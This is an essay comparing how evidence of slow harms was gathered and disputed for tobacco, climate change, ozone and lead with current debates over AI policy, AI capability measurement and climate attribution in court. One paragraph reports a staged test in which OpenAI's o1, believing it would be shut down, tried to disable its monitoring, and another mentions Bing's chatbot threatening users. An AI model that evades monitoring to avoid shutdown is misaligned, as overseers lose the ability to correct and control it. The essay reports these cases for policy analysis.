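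The Surgeon General, the US government's leading public health doctor, appointed the Advisory Committee on Smoking and Health to review this evidence. The committee thanked Doll, Hammond and Cornfield for their help, but also the large cigarette companies and Clarence Little, the scientific director of the industry's research committee. The advisory committee considered how strong the association was, whether different studies agreed, whether smoking came before the disease and whether the biology made sense. In 1964 it concluded that cigarette smoking causes lung cancer in men, and that the evidence for women, though more limited, pointed the same way.

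### Climate change: from prediction to detection

Climate scientists predicted warming from a known cause before anyone could detect it, whereas doctors had counted deaths before they looked for a cause. In 1979 a US National Academy of Sciences panel, chaired by the meteorologist Jule Charney, used physics and early computer models to estimate that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C. In 1988 two United Nations agencies set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) to assess the research every few years, and its findings about human responsibility became steadily firmer.

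| Year of IPCC report | Finding |
|---|---|
| 1990 | Emissions will warm the planet, but the warming so far could be largely natural; clear detection is probably a decade or more away |
| 1995 | The balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on the climate |
| 2001 | Greenhouse gases likely caused most of the warming of the past 50 years (at least a 66% chance) |
| 2007 | The same, now very likely (above 90%) |
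| 2013 | Human influence is extremely likely to be the main cause of warming since the mid-20th century (at least 95%) |
| 2021 | Human influence has unequivocally warmed the air, oceans and land |

Scientists settled the cause of global warming well before they could closely estimate how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide would produce. The IPCC repeated Charney's 1979 range of 1.5 to 4.5°C in 2013, and narrowed it to 2.5 to 4°C only in 2021. A government that wanted a narrower estimate before acting would have waited more than forty years.

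### Honest delay and manufactured doubt

Manufactured doubt is an organised effort by an industry to make settled or strengthening evidence look uncertain. It is hard to recognise from the arguments alone, because honest sceptics often make the same ones. According to an interview reproduced in *Diagnosis* (2022), Little criticised Hammond and Horn for ignoring personality and previous infections, and Joseph Berkson, a statistician at the Mayo Foundation, shared his view. Berkson continued to disagree after the 1964 report. Fisher was a paid consultant to British tobacco manufacturers, but his objection was scientifically legitimate and led to a better argument against his position.

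A more useful test is whether doubters change their views in response to evidence. Korteweg (1956), in *The Significance of Selection in Prospective Investigations*, thought mathematical proof against smoking would never be possible. He asked instead for strong signs that smoking was an important cause and good reason to think nothing else was the main one. He added that the longer people searched for another main cause without success, the less likely it was to exist. The IPCC was cautious in a similar way in 1990. It estimated how long detection would take, and it revised its position as the evidence came in.

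In 2003, nearly four decades after the Surgeon General's report, British American Tobacco told the US Congress that the mechanism by which smoking might cause disease had not been "scientifically established", according to *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation*. By then researchers had followed smokers for half a century. The company had moved the question from whether smoking kills people to exactly how it does, which can remain unsettled indefinitely.

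### How the doubt strategy worked

In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the main history of the strategy, the historians of science Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway trace its use from tobacco through acid rain and the ozone layer to climate change.

In January 1954 the American cigarette companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", a newspaper advertisement that called the public's health a basic responsibility. They promised to research the health effects of smoking through a new Tobacco Industry Research Committee, and Clarence Cook Little became its scientific director. A company that promises to look into a problem appears responsible and has a reason to ask everyone else to wait for the results.

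The committee then paid for research, much of it on other possible causes of disease or on subjects unrelated to smoking. *How Silicon Valley Uses Big Tobacco, Pharma, and Oil Tactics* (Jones and Sunderland, 2025) notes that much of this work passed peer review. Individual studies could be sound, but the choice of questions was misleading, because a hundred competent papers on other causes of lung cancer make the subject look unsettled even if none of them weakens the case against cigarettes.

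When legislators considered acting, the industry's defenders asked for more proof. A cancer doctor told Congress in 1965, a year after the Surgeon General's report, that "we should take no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer wrote that the science of global warming was "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". Singer was right that much was uncertain. The IPCC reported the same year that it could not yet separate human warming from natural variation. But it also expected substantial warming if emissions continued, so uncertainty about the exact size of the likely harm did not by itself make waiting safe.

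The last part of the strategy was to reuse the same experts. Singer disputed the evidence on acid rain, ozone depletion, second-hand smoke and climate change. Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the National Academy of Sciences, ran a medical research programme for the tobacco company R. J. Reynolds, then helped found an institute that attacked climate science. Few of these subjects were close to their own research. Oreskes and Conway think the men acted mainly from a Cold War belief that regulation was a step towards socialism, though the industries that benefited had a financial motive. Internal documents released in later lawsuits show that tobacco companies spread doubt on purpose.

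One serious criticism of Oreskes and Conway's account concerns another physicist, William Nierenberg. He chaired the committee behind *Changing Climate*, a 1983 National Academy report with a fairly calm view of global warming. Oreskes and Conway argue that he played down the scientists' concern by giving prominence to economists who expected people to adapt. In a 2010 article, his son Nicolas and two co-authors examined the committee's records. They argued that the report reflected what its members had agreed, and that many experts at the time also favoured more research over immediate cuts. The son is hardly neutral, but he raises a fair question. If he is right, some of the calm of the 1980s was honest opinion that later looked complacent. The criticism shows how easily a historian who knows the outcome can mistake ordinary caution for obstruction, though it does not affect the evidence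 on tobacco.

The strategy of spreading doubt also cannot explain delay on its own. Oreskes and Conway report that industries used similar tactics over the ozone layer, yet within a few years governments agreed to control the chemicals that damage it. Doubt probably delays action most when the action would be expensive.

### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, was deciding whether to sign SB 1047, a bill to regulate the most capable AI models. That month, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) wrote in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that if lawmakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of risk should meet a high standard. Newsom vetoed the bill, saying that California's approach must rest on empirical evidence and science.

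The case for a high standard of evidence is stronger than the comparison with tobacco suggests, because a badly aimed law can do more harm than good. Some existing rules apply to any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and Bommasani and his co-authors saw no solid evidence for the thresholds chosen. They wanted researchers to measure marginal risk, the danger AI adds to what people can already do with tools such as search engines. Without that comparison, a government could burden a useful technology and leave people no safer. They also asked for more transparency, early-warning tests and reports of harm after release. And they proposed a plan that would set out in advance which findings should lead to which policies, so that people who disagree about how likely a danger is could still agree on what to do if it appeared. The tobacco companies, by contrast, demanded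 proof without ever saying what proof would be enough.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that a high bar for evidence can prevent that evidence from becoming available. AI companies hold much of the relevant information and have little reason to publish what makes them look bad. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the fault but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers commonly advise firms not to put dangers in writing, since the documents may be used against them in court. A government that acts only on existing evidence will also neglect harms that are hard to measure.

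Casper and his co-authors base their main proposal on a distinction between substantive rules, which limit what companies may do with AI, and process rules, which govern how they go about it, for instance by making them register models or report incidents. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but say it is a reason to hurry with process rules, because these produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures, including independent risk assessments, protection for whistleblowers and reports on how people use a system after its release. By their count, the United States had fully adopted only one of them, a government institute for AI safety, as of February 2025. A threshold based on computing power is less of a problem for process rules, because the harm from setting it wrongly is some unnecessary paperwork.

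They also set the 1965 and 1990 statements beside a 2024 letter against SB 1047 and invite readers to guess which is which. The wording is similar, but honest sceptics have used the same words. The complaint about conflicts of interest is stronger. Five of the 17 people who wrote the 2024 statement had ties to companies that AI rules might affect, and the original version did not disclose those ties. A later version noted that several authors had other affiliations but did not name them. The statement should have disclosed the ties, although they do not make its argument wrong.

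The two sides are close on most practical questions. The 2024 statement says that a registry of powerful models might help and that disclosure rules need further study, whereas Casper and his co-authors would make both compulsory now. Their argument is better, at least for slow harms. Doll and Hill could do their work because hospitals told them who was ill. Someone studying the long-term effects of AI needs comparable records of who uses it, how much and for what, and mostly the companies have them. Waiting to collect these records is even more harmful when the effects take years to appear. But process rules alone do not help if a harm becomes irreversible before the evidence is clear. Governments would then have to choose substantive limits under uncertainty, and neither paper specifies how much evidence should be enough.

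### The California report

After his veto, Newsom asked three academics to lead a study of the subject. The resulting paper, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), shares several authors with the 2024 statement but takes a broader view of evidence. They accept computer modelling, simulated tests and historical comparisons as well as observed harm. They point out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would cause extensive damage.

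The nuclear example is easy because physicists understand the weapon extremely well. AI tests are harder to interpret. The California Report on Frontier AI Policy cites one in which researchers led o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, to believe that it was being monitored and would be shut down for pursuing its goal. In 5% of runs, it tried to disable the monitoring. The result shows that a model could behave this way in a staged situation, but not how often it would do so in ordinary use. The comparison with tobacco and oil has a different weakness, because the danger proved real in both cases and a fair sample would include false alarms. These cases are better evidence of how companies treat inconvenient findings than of how dangerous AI is.

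The California report states that it is not suggesting AI companies have the same motives as tobacco or oil companies. Many AI firms have called for transparency and published safety plans, and some of their executives have publicly warned of the dangers. The report adds that only time will show whether the companies live up to these statements. Jones and Sunderland judge the technology industry much more harshly. They cite Reuters reporting that Google's reviewers had at least three AI papers changed to avoid casting its technology in a negative light. They also quote a former Facebook executive who told Congress that "we took a page from Big Tobacco's playbook", but he was talking about making the product addictive, not hiding evidence. Much of their evidence concerns social media, so it is less relevant to the companies that build the most capable AI models.

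There is a case for disclosure even when a company sincerely wants safety, because it still gains from releasing good news and holding back bad news. In a 2024 index cited in the California report, large AI developers scored an average of 31% for openness about how they reduce risks and 15% for openness about their models' effects once in use. The report therefore recommends a policy of "trust but verify", with published safety information, outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting harm.

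### A scientific panel for AI

AI already has a rough counterpart to the IPCC. The *International AI Safety Report*, first published in full in January 2025, brought together 96 experts, with an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries and several international bodies. It records where the experts agreed and disagreed. Some thought serious harm from large-scale job losses, AI-assisted attacks or loss of control over AI was decades away, while others thought it could come within months. Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* urges governments to help experts move from such a summary towards consensus, including on what they do not know.

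*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes this role for NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences. Its researchers have the technical knowledge, but many of them work for the companies that the policy would affect. Casper and his co-authors note that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at the 2023 conference. The Surgeon General's committee took evidence from cigarette companies but left the judgement to people outside those companies, and a panel drawn from NeurIPS would need a similar separation.

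## Long measurement series that made trends visible

A scientific panel can only assess what somebody has measured. For a slow harm, the most useful evidence often comes from measuring one thing the same way for decades. Such a record lets anyone compare the present with conditions that few people remember, so a shifting baseline matters less.

A measurement series is most useful in a political dispute if it has four properties. Its method stays the same, so a change in the numbers reflects a change in the world. It begins before the dispute, so nobody can say that one side chose a convenient starting point. The people who run it are independent of the industry whose effects they measure, and a single chart can show the result.

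### Carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa

In 1958 Charles David Keeling, a chemist at the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California, began measuring carbon dioxide near the summit of Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii. That April the air contained less than 320 parts per million (ppm). In April 2026 it contained about 431 ppm, according to Scientific American's *Carbon dioxide levels in the atmosphere just hit a 'depressing' new record*.

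Early measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide were too erratic to show a trend. *The Mauna Loa Carbon Dioxide Record* (Sundquist and Keeling, 2009) explains that Charles David Keeling used a more accurate method and found almost the same value, about 310 ppm, wherever he sampled remote air. Roger Revelle, who brought him to Scripps, favoured large surveys about once a decade, but Keeling also measured continuously. Within a few years he had found a seasonal cycle, caused by the growth and decay of northern plants, and a steady rise at about half the rate of industrial emissions. The Scripps CO2 Program's *Keeling Curve Lessons* argues that if readings had been taken only every decade or so, critics could have asked whether the rise was a random fluctuation, or whether the newer readings were comparable with the older ones.

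Keeping the method fixed took a lot of work. Keeling's analyser compared air with bottled reference gas, so an error in the reference gas would affect the record. His staff compared each working bottle 20 to 30 times in the field with a longer-lasting one. They compared the longer-lasting bottles with others kept at Scripps at least 50 times before use and again afterwards, and checked some of the Scripps bottles at least 150 times against gas they had measured directly.

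In the early 1970s, Keeling's team discovered an error in every carbon dioxide reading. Their bottles of reference gas held carbon dioxide in nitrogen, and the analysers responded differently to carbon dioxide in ordinary air, which contains oxygen. Keeling had to raise the whole series by 2.5 to 4 ppm. Most conclusions still held because they depended on differences between readings. A long series stays comparable if researchers work out how each change in method affects the numbers and correct the old readings.

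Keeling nearly lost the record several times. In 1963 budget cuts hit the US Weather Bureau, which ran the observatory, and the measurements stopped briefly in 1964 before the National Science Foundation stepped in. In the 1970s and 1980s, officials at the foundation and at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) tried to move all carbon dioxide monitoring to NOAA. The Department of Energy provided money, but at one point required two new discoveries a year. Scientific American's *Uncertain Future for Iconic "Keeling Curve" CO2 Measurements* reported that the National Science Foundation stopped paying in the early 2010s and the yearly budget fell from about $700,000 to $350,000. A private grant of $500,000 over five years then eased the shortage.

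Proposed budget cuts now threaten the observatory itself. The Trump administration asked Congress to eliminate NOAA's research office in the 2026 budget, but Congress kept it. The administration made the same request for 2027. A House committee has proposed keeping the office with 2% less money, but the Senate had no bill by late July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) FY2027 Budget Request and Appropriations* (2026).

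Keeling concluded from the 1963 crisis that long environmental records "have no particular priority in the funding world", as quoted in Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *Maunaloa research station, vital to global CO2 data, could close* (2025). Political hostility is only part of the difficulty. Revkin's *Sustaining Long-Term Science in a Short-Term World* quotes the physicist Will Happer, who thinks more carbon dioxide is good for the planet but wants to maintain the measurements. Happer complained that Congress asks scientists who have measured something for decades, "Aren't you finished yet?"

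NOAA has measured carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa since 1974, using separate instruments from the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, so each programme can check the other's results. But both use the same observatory, so closing it would threaten both programmes.

Keeling's son Ralph, who now runs the Scripps programme, told KPBS that the record helped persuade the US government that greenhouse gases endanger the public (*How San Diego climate research shaped a landmark greenhouse gas ruling*, 2026). But the EPA could repeal that finding in 2026 on legal grounds without showing that the measurements were wrong.

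### Ozone at Halley Bay

The British Antarctic Survey began measuring ozone at Halley Bay, on the Antarctic coast, in the international research year of 1957–58, when Keeling started at Mauna Loa. Its instrument compared sunlight at ultraviolet wavelengths that ozone absorbs strongly with sunlight at wavelengths it absorbs weakly. In 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin reported that average October ozone above the station had fallen from about 300 Dobson units, the standard measure, to about 200 in 1984.

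NASA's Nimbus 7 satellite had also recorded the loss. NASA's software flagged values below 180 units as probable errors because nobody had seen ozone that low, but it kept them, contrary to a popular story that the computers threw them away. NASA scientists noticed the flagged readings in 1984 and compared them with reports from a ground instrument at the South Pole, which showed normal ozone but later proved to be wrong. The NASA team was still working on the problem when Farman and his colleagues published. In 1986 the team confirmed the loss and showed that it extended over all of Antarctica.

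The satellite began measuring only in 1978, too late to show Antarctic ozone levels before the decline. Halley Bay had two decades of earlier readings, but only from one place. Scientists still use both satellites and ground instruments. *Expanding the Watch* (Dulguerov, Kaveri and Moreno Valero, 2026) explains that satellites cover oceans and polar regions where ground stations are sparse, while ground instruments provide stable readings for checking the satellites. These checks matter because ozone recovers so slowly that an error of a few per cent could hide the trend.

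Governments agreed to control the chemicals responsible in 1987, helped by several advantages that climate negotiators lacked.

### Lead in blood and petrol

Health surveys can show how much of a pollutant has entered people's bodies. Between February 1976 and February 1980, US government researchers took blood from nearly 10,000 people for a national health and nutrition survey. Annest and colleagues (1983), in *Chronological Trend in Blood Lead Levels between 1976 and 1980*, found that the average blood lead level fell by 37%, from 14.6 to 9.2 micrograms per decilitre. Over the same period, the amount of lead refiners added to petrol fell by roughly half.

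The survey teams moved around the country, so the fall in blood lead might have reflected where and when they took samples. Annest and colleagues adjusted for season, region, income and other differences, and checked for changes in laboratory measurement. Blood lead had still fallen in both sexes and in all the racial and age groups they examined. They concluded that the reduction of lead in petrol was the most likely explanation. A correlation over four years could not prove this alone, but people were known to inhale lead from exhaust, and no other source had changed enough to explain so large a fall.

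The survey had no baseline from before the dispute because regulators had already begun to restrict lead in petrol. But the government ran it for general health purposes, so neither side could easily claim it was designed to produce a particular answer about petrol. When the survey was repeated in 1988–1991, average blood lead was below 3 micrograms.

### Detecting hidden emissions

A long series can also expose cheating. If scientists know the size of a stock and how quickly natural processes remove it, they can calculate how much people have added. Each year, natural processes remove about 2% of the atmosphere's CFC-11, an ozone-depleting gas that manufacturers once used in refrigerators and foam. If the air holds 1,000 units and nobody emits any more, the stock should fall by about 20 units in a year. If it falls by only 10, people must have added about 10, regardless of what governments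 report.

In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, Montzka and colleagues (2018) found that the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed after 2012. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, although countries had reported almost no new production. Leaks from old foam and refrigerators could not plausibly explain the increase on their own. In 2019 Rigby and colleagues used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace 40 to 60% of the rise to eastern China. The Chinese authorities stepped up enforcement, and global emissions fell sharply that year.

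The stations were too sparse to locate the rest. Dulguerov and colleagues recount that in 2021 governments asked for a study of the gaps, and that by 2025, seven years after the discovery, they were advancing pilot projects. Measurements also imply that the world emitted about 14,200 tonnes of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, in 2023, while known sources and reported reductions imply between 1,600 and 3,700 tonnes. Scientists can therefore show that the reports are incomplete without knowing who is responsible.

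Atmospheric monitoring works because gases escape into air that anyone can sample. An AI company's unreleased models stay on its own computers, so outsiders can measure them only with the company's permission.

### AI capability and automation

The main AI measurement series track what AI systems can do or how quickly companies improve them. They measure a possible cause of harm, so they provide little information about accumulated effects such as lost human influence. They also have the four properties only in part.

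| Series | Fixed method | Baseline | Independence | One clear chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | Partly: tasks change, but METR retests older models | Partly: includes models from 2019, tested later | Mostly: needs companies to provide access | Yes, but easy to misread |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Partly: new tests can change old scores | Partly: includes older models, scored later | Mostly: some industry funding for tests | Yes, but in abstract units |
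| Companies' own measures | No: each company chooses and revises them | Weak: early data are incomplete or private | No, apart from occasional outside reviews | Sometimes, with much of the evidence withheld |

AI researchers can test an old model again if its developer keeps it available, an advantage Keeling lacked because he could not go back and measure the air of 1958 with a new instrument.

METR is a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, a time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that a model should complete with a stated probability. METR usually pays skilled people to attempt each task and averages their successful times. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve, which can be written as:

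P(t) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^k]

P(t) is the probability that the model completes a task that takes a person time t. The 50% time horizon, h, is the value of t at which this probability is one half, and k determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Neither figure measures how long the model can work unattended.

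To estimate the 50% horizon, METR needs tasks on which the model often fails. Once a model completes most of the longest tasks, METR has few failures from which to estimate where the curve crosses 50%, so it has to extend the curve beyond the data. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 already ran from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

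Changing the tasks is also a problem because it can change the slope of the trend. When METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time for models since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. Keeling's correction, by contrast, had moved the whole record in one direction.

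A steady doubling time for AI time horizons need not mean steady progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

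The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that internal data from OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real work. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's chart imply. This is a good reason not to treat a time horizon as a forecast of which jobs AI can do, and METR warns against that too. But Naam's evidence relies on the companies' figures, so it is less independent than METR's series.

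METR has since tried to fix two problems with its tasks, which were too tidy and included too few long ones. On 20 November 2026 it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that capabilities are "getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but METR's staff judged that none of the evaluations designed by models were useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Open-ended tasks are more like research, but scoring them requires more human judgement, which makes it harder to keep the method fixed.

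The Epoch Capabilities Index, produced by the research institute Epoch AI, combines results from many tests. Its statistical model gives each AI system a capability C and each test a difficulty D, then estimates both from the scores:

Expected score = 1 / [1 + e^(−a(C − D))]

Here *a* describes how sharply a test separates weaker systems from stronger ones. If a system's capability equals a test's difficulty, its expected score is 50%. Epoch can therefore compare systems that took different tests, and can add harder tests when the old ones become too easy. But the scale has no natural unit, and a new test can alter the estimates for old systems. Developers may also train their models to do well on the tests. Epoch is separate from the developers, though OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, one of Epoch's mathematics tests.

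Anthropic uses its own version of the index to track its progress. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining the company and concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that its models were probably improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate from the index was 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. One possible reason for the lower figure is that the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, in which case part of the apparent acceleration comes from a poor baseline.

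Employees' impressions are even less reliable as a measure of progress. In informal polls and interviews, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. A worker's productivity is different from a company's rate of progress, and the gap between 12 and 2 shows why one cannot be used to measure the other.

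The wording of a company's report can matter as much as the measurement. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the public statement was defensible, but it concealed how close the company was to a factor of 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

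A series limited to public models can miss an acceleration. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone are consistent with one jump and otherwise steady progress. The acceleration becomes clear only when METR includes Anthropic's unreleased models, which it could do only because the company let it see the data.

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, but Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that this made the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said publishing the details could help competitors go faster and so increase the danger. That is a serious reason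 for secrecy, but secrecy leaves the public relying on one evaluator's judgement. A second evaluator with the same access could check METR's conclusions without publishing the details, much as NOAA and Scripps check each other's readings at Mauna Loa.

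## Tracing particular harms to a diffuse cause

A long record can show that the planet is warming or that AI systems are becoming more capable, but not whether warming caused a particular flood or whether a particular graduate is out of work because of AI. Climate scientists can now estimate how much warming changed the odds of a particular flood. Economists are trying to do something similar for AI and jobs, but they have a much weaker basis for comparison.

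### How event attribution works

Event attribution means estimating how much a long-term cause changed the probability or severity of one event. Researchers first define the event, for example as an average summer temperature above a certain level across a certain region. They then estimate its yearly probability in the present climate, p₁, and in a climate without human warming, p₀. Nobody can observe the second climate, so researchers simulate it with computer models or infer it from how the odds have shifted as the planet warmed. Finally, they compare the two probabilities:

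Probability ratio = p₁ / p₀

Fraction of attributable risk = 1 − p₀ / p₁

Suppose warming raises the yearly chance of a heatwave from 1% to 4%. The probability ratio is 4 and the fraction of attributable risk is 75%. Over a century, people would expect four such heatwaves instead of one, so three of the four are due to warming, although nobody can say which three. The 75% describes the heatwave's probability, not its temperature. A heatwave that became four times as likely may be only a degree or so hotter than it would have been without warming, so researchers often report the change in temperature too.

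In the founding study, *Human Contribution to the European Heatwave of 2003* (2004), Stott, Stone and Allen used a threshold for average summer temperature that a large region of Europe had exceeded in 2003 but in no other year since 1851. They concluded, with more than 90% confidence, that human influence had at least doubled the risk of such a summer. Their central estimate was a fourfold increase, with a range of twofold to tenfold, according to the Encyclopedia of the Environment's *Attribution of singular weather events to climate change*. The fraction of attributable risk was therefore 75% (range 50% to 90%).

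Stott and his co-authors wrote that whether warming had simply caused the heatwave was an "ill-posed question", because almost any such event could have happened by chance (quoted in Inkstain's *European Heat Wave*, 2004). The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) likewise said that scientists could attribute a change in an event's probability to warming, but not the individual event. The doubling in probability still matters in law, because many civil courts ask whether the alleged cause more likely than not produced the harm, and a probability ratio above 2 puts the fraction of attributable risk above 50%.

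World Weather Attribution, an international group of scientists, does this kind of analysis within days or weeks of a disaster. Its researchers fit a statistical curve that shifts with global temperature to local weather records, then use it to estimate the event's probability at today's temperature and at the pre-industrial one. They repeat the comparison in several climate models, drop those that simulate such weather badly, and combine the results from the rest. They can work fast because the method has already been peer-reviewed and most of the model runs already exist, but they usually publish each result before peer review.

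Estimates of how much warming changed the odds of an extreme weather event depend on how researchers define the event. Average temperatures over a whole region and season vary less from year to year than one city's hottest afternoon, so the same warming changes the odds of an extreme average more. Researchers also tend to study weather that has just done serious damage. Their results may be right for each event, but averaging them wouldn't show how warming affects weather in general.

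### From warming to individual companies

In 2025 two papers in *Nature* extended the method from total human emissions to those of individual fossil fuel and cement producers, known as carbon majors. One of them, *Systematic attribution of heatwaves to the emissions of carbon majors* (Quilcaille, Gudmundsson and colleagues, 2025), examined 213 heatwaves reported between 2000 and 2023. It estimated how much warming had changed each heatwave, then divided that change between the emissions of 180 producers and all other emissions. Warming had made all 213 heatwaves more likely, and a quarter of them would have been virtually impossible without it. The 180 producers accounted for about half of the increase in heatwave intensity since 1850–1900.

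A single company's emissions can make a heatwave thousands of times more likely and still leave it very unlikely. Carbon Brief's *Study links world's top oil and gas firms* reports that emissions linked to Saudi Aramco made the heatwaves 0.04°C hotter on average, out of a total of 1.7°C, but made 51 of them at least 10,000 times more likely. A ratio that large is possible when the starting probability is close to zero. For example, a rise in the yearly chance of a heatwave from one in a billion to one in 100,000 is a 10,000-fold increase.

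The choice of baseline also matters. Quilcaille and his colleagues calculated that each producer's emissions were enough to make possible between 16 and 53 heatwaves that would have been virtually impossible in a pre-industrial climate. Across all 180 producers, those counts add up to at least 2,880, although the study covered only 213 heatwaves, because many of the same heatwaves are counted for more than one producer. Removing Saudi Aramco's 0.04°C of warming from today's climate instead would probably make most of the heatwaves only slightly less likely. The company's share of the extra heat, about 2%, is a better guide to its responsibility than the probability ratio from either baseline.

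Scientific American notes that the uncertainty for individual companies is often large, partly because the most extreme heatwaves are so rare. The list of heatwaves is also incomplete, since the analysis can't include those that went unreported. Quilcaille and colleagues themselves called for fuller records in a 2026 conference abstract.

Callahan and Mankin (2025), in *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability*, extended the causal chain to economic losses. They started with the emissions from each company's operations and from customers' use of its products, then estimated the resulting rise in extreme heat and how much that heat had reduced economic output. They estimated that emissions linked to Chevron caused losses of $791 billion to $3.6 trillion between 1991 and 2020. They concluded that the scientific case for climate liability "is closed".

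That is a fair claim about whether scientists can connect a company to a loss, but the top of the Chevron range is more than four times the bottom, and a court awarding damages needs one figure. The estimate depends on a statistical relationship between heat and economic growth as well as on climate models. It also assigns to Chevron the emissions of drivers who burned its petrol, a judgement about responsibility that cannot be derived from a climate model. It covers only extreme heat, and Dartmouth's *Science lays out framework to assess climate liability of fossil fuel majors* explains that communities in North Carolina flooded by Hurricane Helene in 2024 could not readily use it.

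### What courts have done with the evidence

In 2015 Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer and mountain guide, sued the German energy company RWE because a lake below a melting glacier threatened to flood his house. RWE had produced 0.38% of global emissions, so he asked it to pay 0.38% of the cost of flood protection, about €17,000, according to Columbia Law School's *What Lliuya v. RWE Means for Climate Change Loss and Damage Claims*.

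A court in Essen dismissed the claim in 2016. According to the law firm Ashurst, the court reasoned that the flood risk would remain without RWE's emissions, that everyone's emissions mix in the air, and that one company's share is too small to matter. This follows the usual "but for" test of whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. The test works badly for cumulative harms. If 263 companies each produced 0.38% of emissions, together they would have caused nearly all the warming, yet each could escape liability by arguing that the others' emissions would have caused the harm anyway.

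The appeal court in Hamm disagreed with the Essen court and took evidence, including on a visit to Peru. In its judgment of 28 May 2025, it accepted that large emitters can in principle be liable under a German law that protects owners from imminent interference with their property, regardless of fault. But it dismissed Lliuya's claim because the risk to his house was too low. It did not allow a further appeal, although CMS's *Hamm Higher Regional Court dismisses Lliuya v RWE climate action* notes that Lliuya could challenge that refusal.

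Lawyers disagree about how much the German judgment helps other claimants. Slaughter and May's *German court dismisses landmark climate case against energy company* refers to the court's "acceptance of climate attribution science", but Lexxion's *C2LI Litigation Brief #2/2025* (2025) reports that the court never assessed that science. Lexxion's account is more plausible, because the claim failed on the earlier question of whether the claimant's house was in danger. Morgan Lewis' *A German Court Goes Green* (2025) adds that the passage on liability does not bind other courts.

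In July 2025 the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion on states' climate duties. The judges accepted that causation is harder to establish for climate change than for local pollution, but said it is not impossible and that courts must examine it case by case. The opinion concerns states, not companies, and is not itself binding.

Multnomah County, Oregon, has sued oil companies over the extreme heat of 2021. In its complaint, which Callahan and Mankin quote in a presentation of their work, the county claims that the heat "was not a natural weather event". Attribution can support such a strong claim only if the event would have been almost impossible without warming. The same presentation quotes a complaint in which towns in Puerto Rico blame oil companies for the hurricanes of 2017, but Callahan and Mankin's method does not cover hurricane losses. According to Insurance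 Journal's *Scientists Tally Oil Majors' Climate Damage With Eye to Legal Liability* (2025), only a small fraction of climate suits worldwide had succeeded by May 2025, and none of those had led to liability damages.

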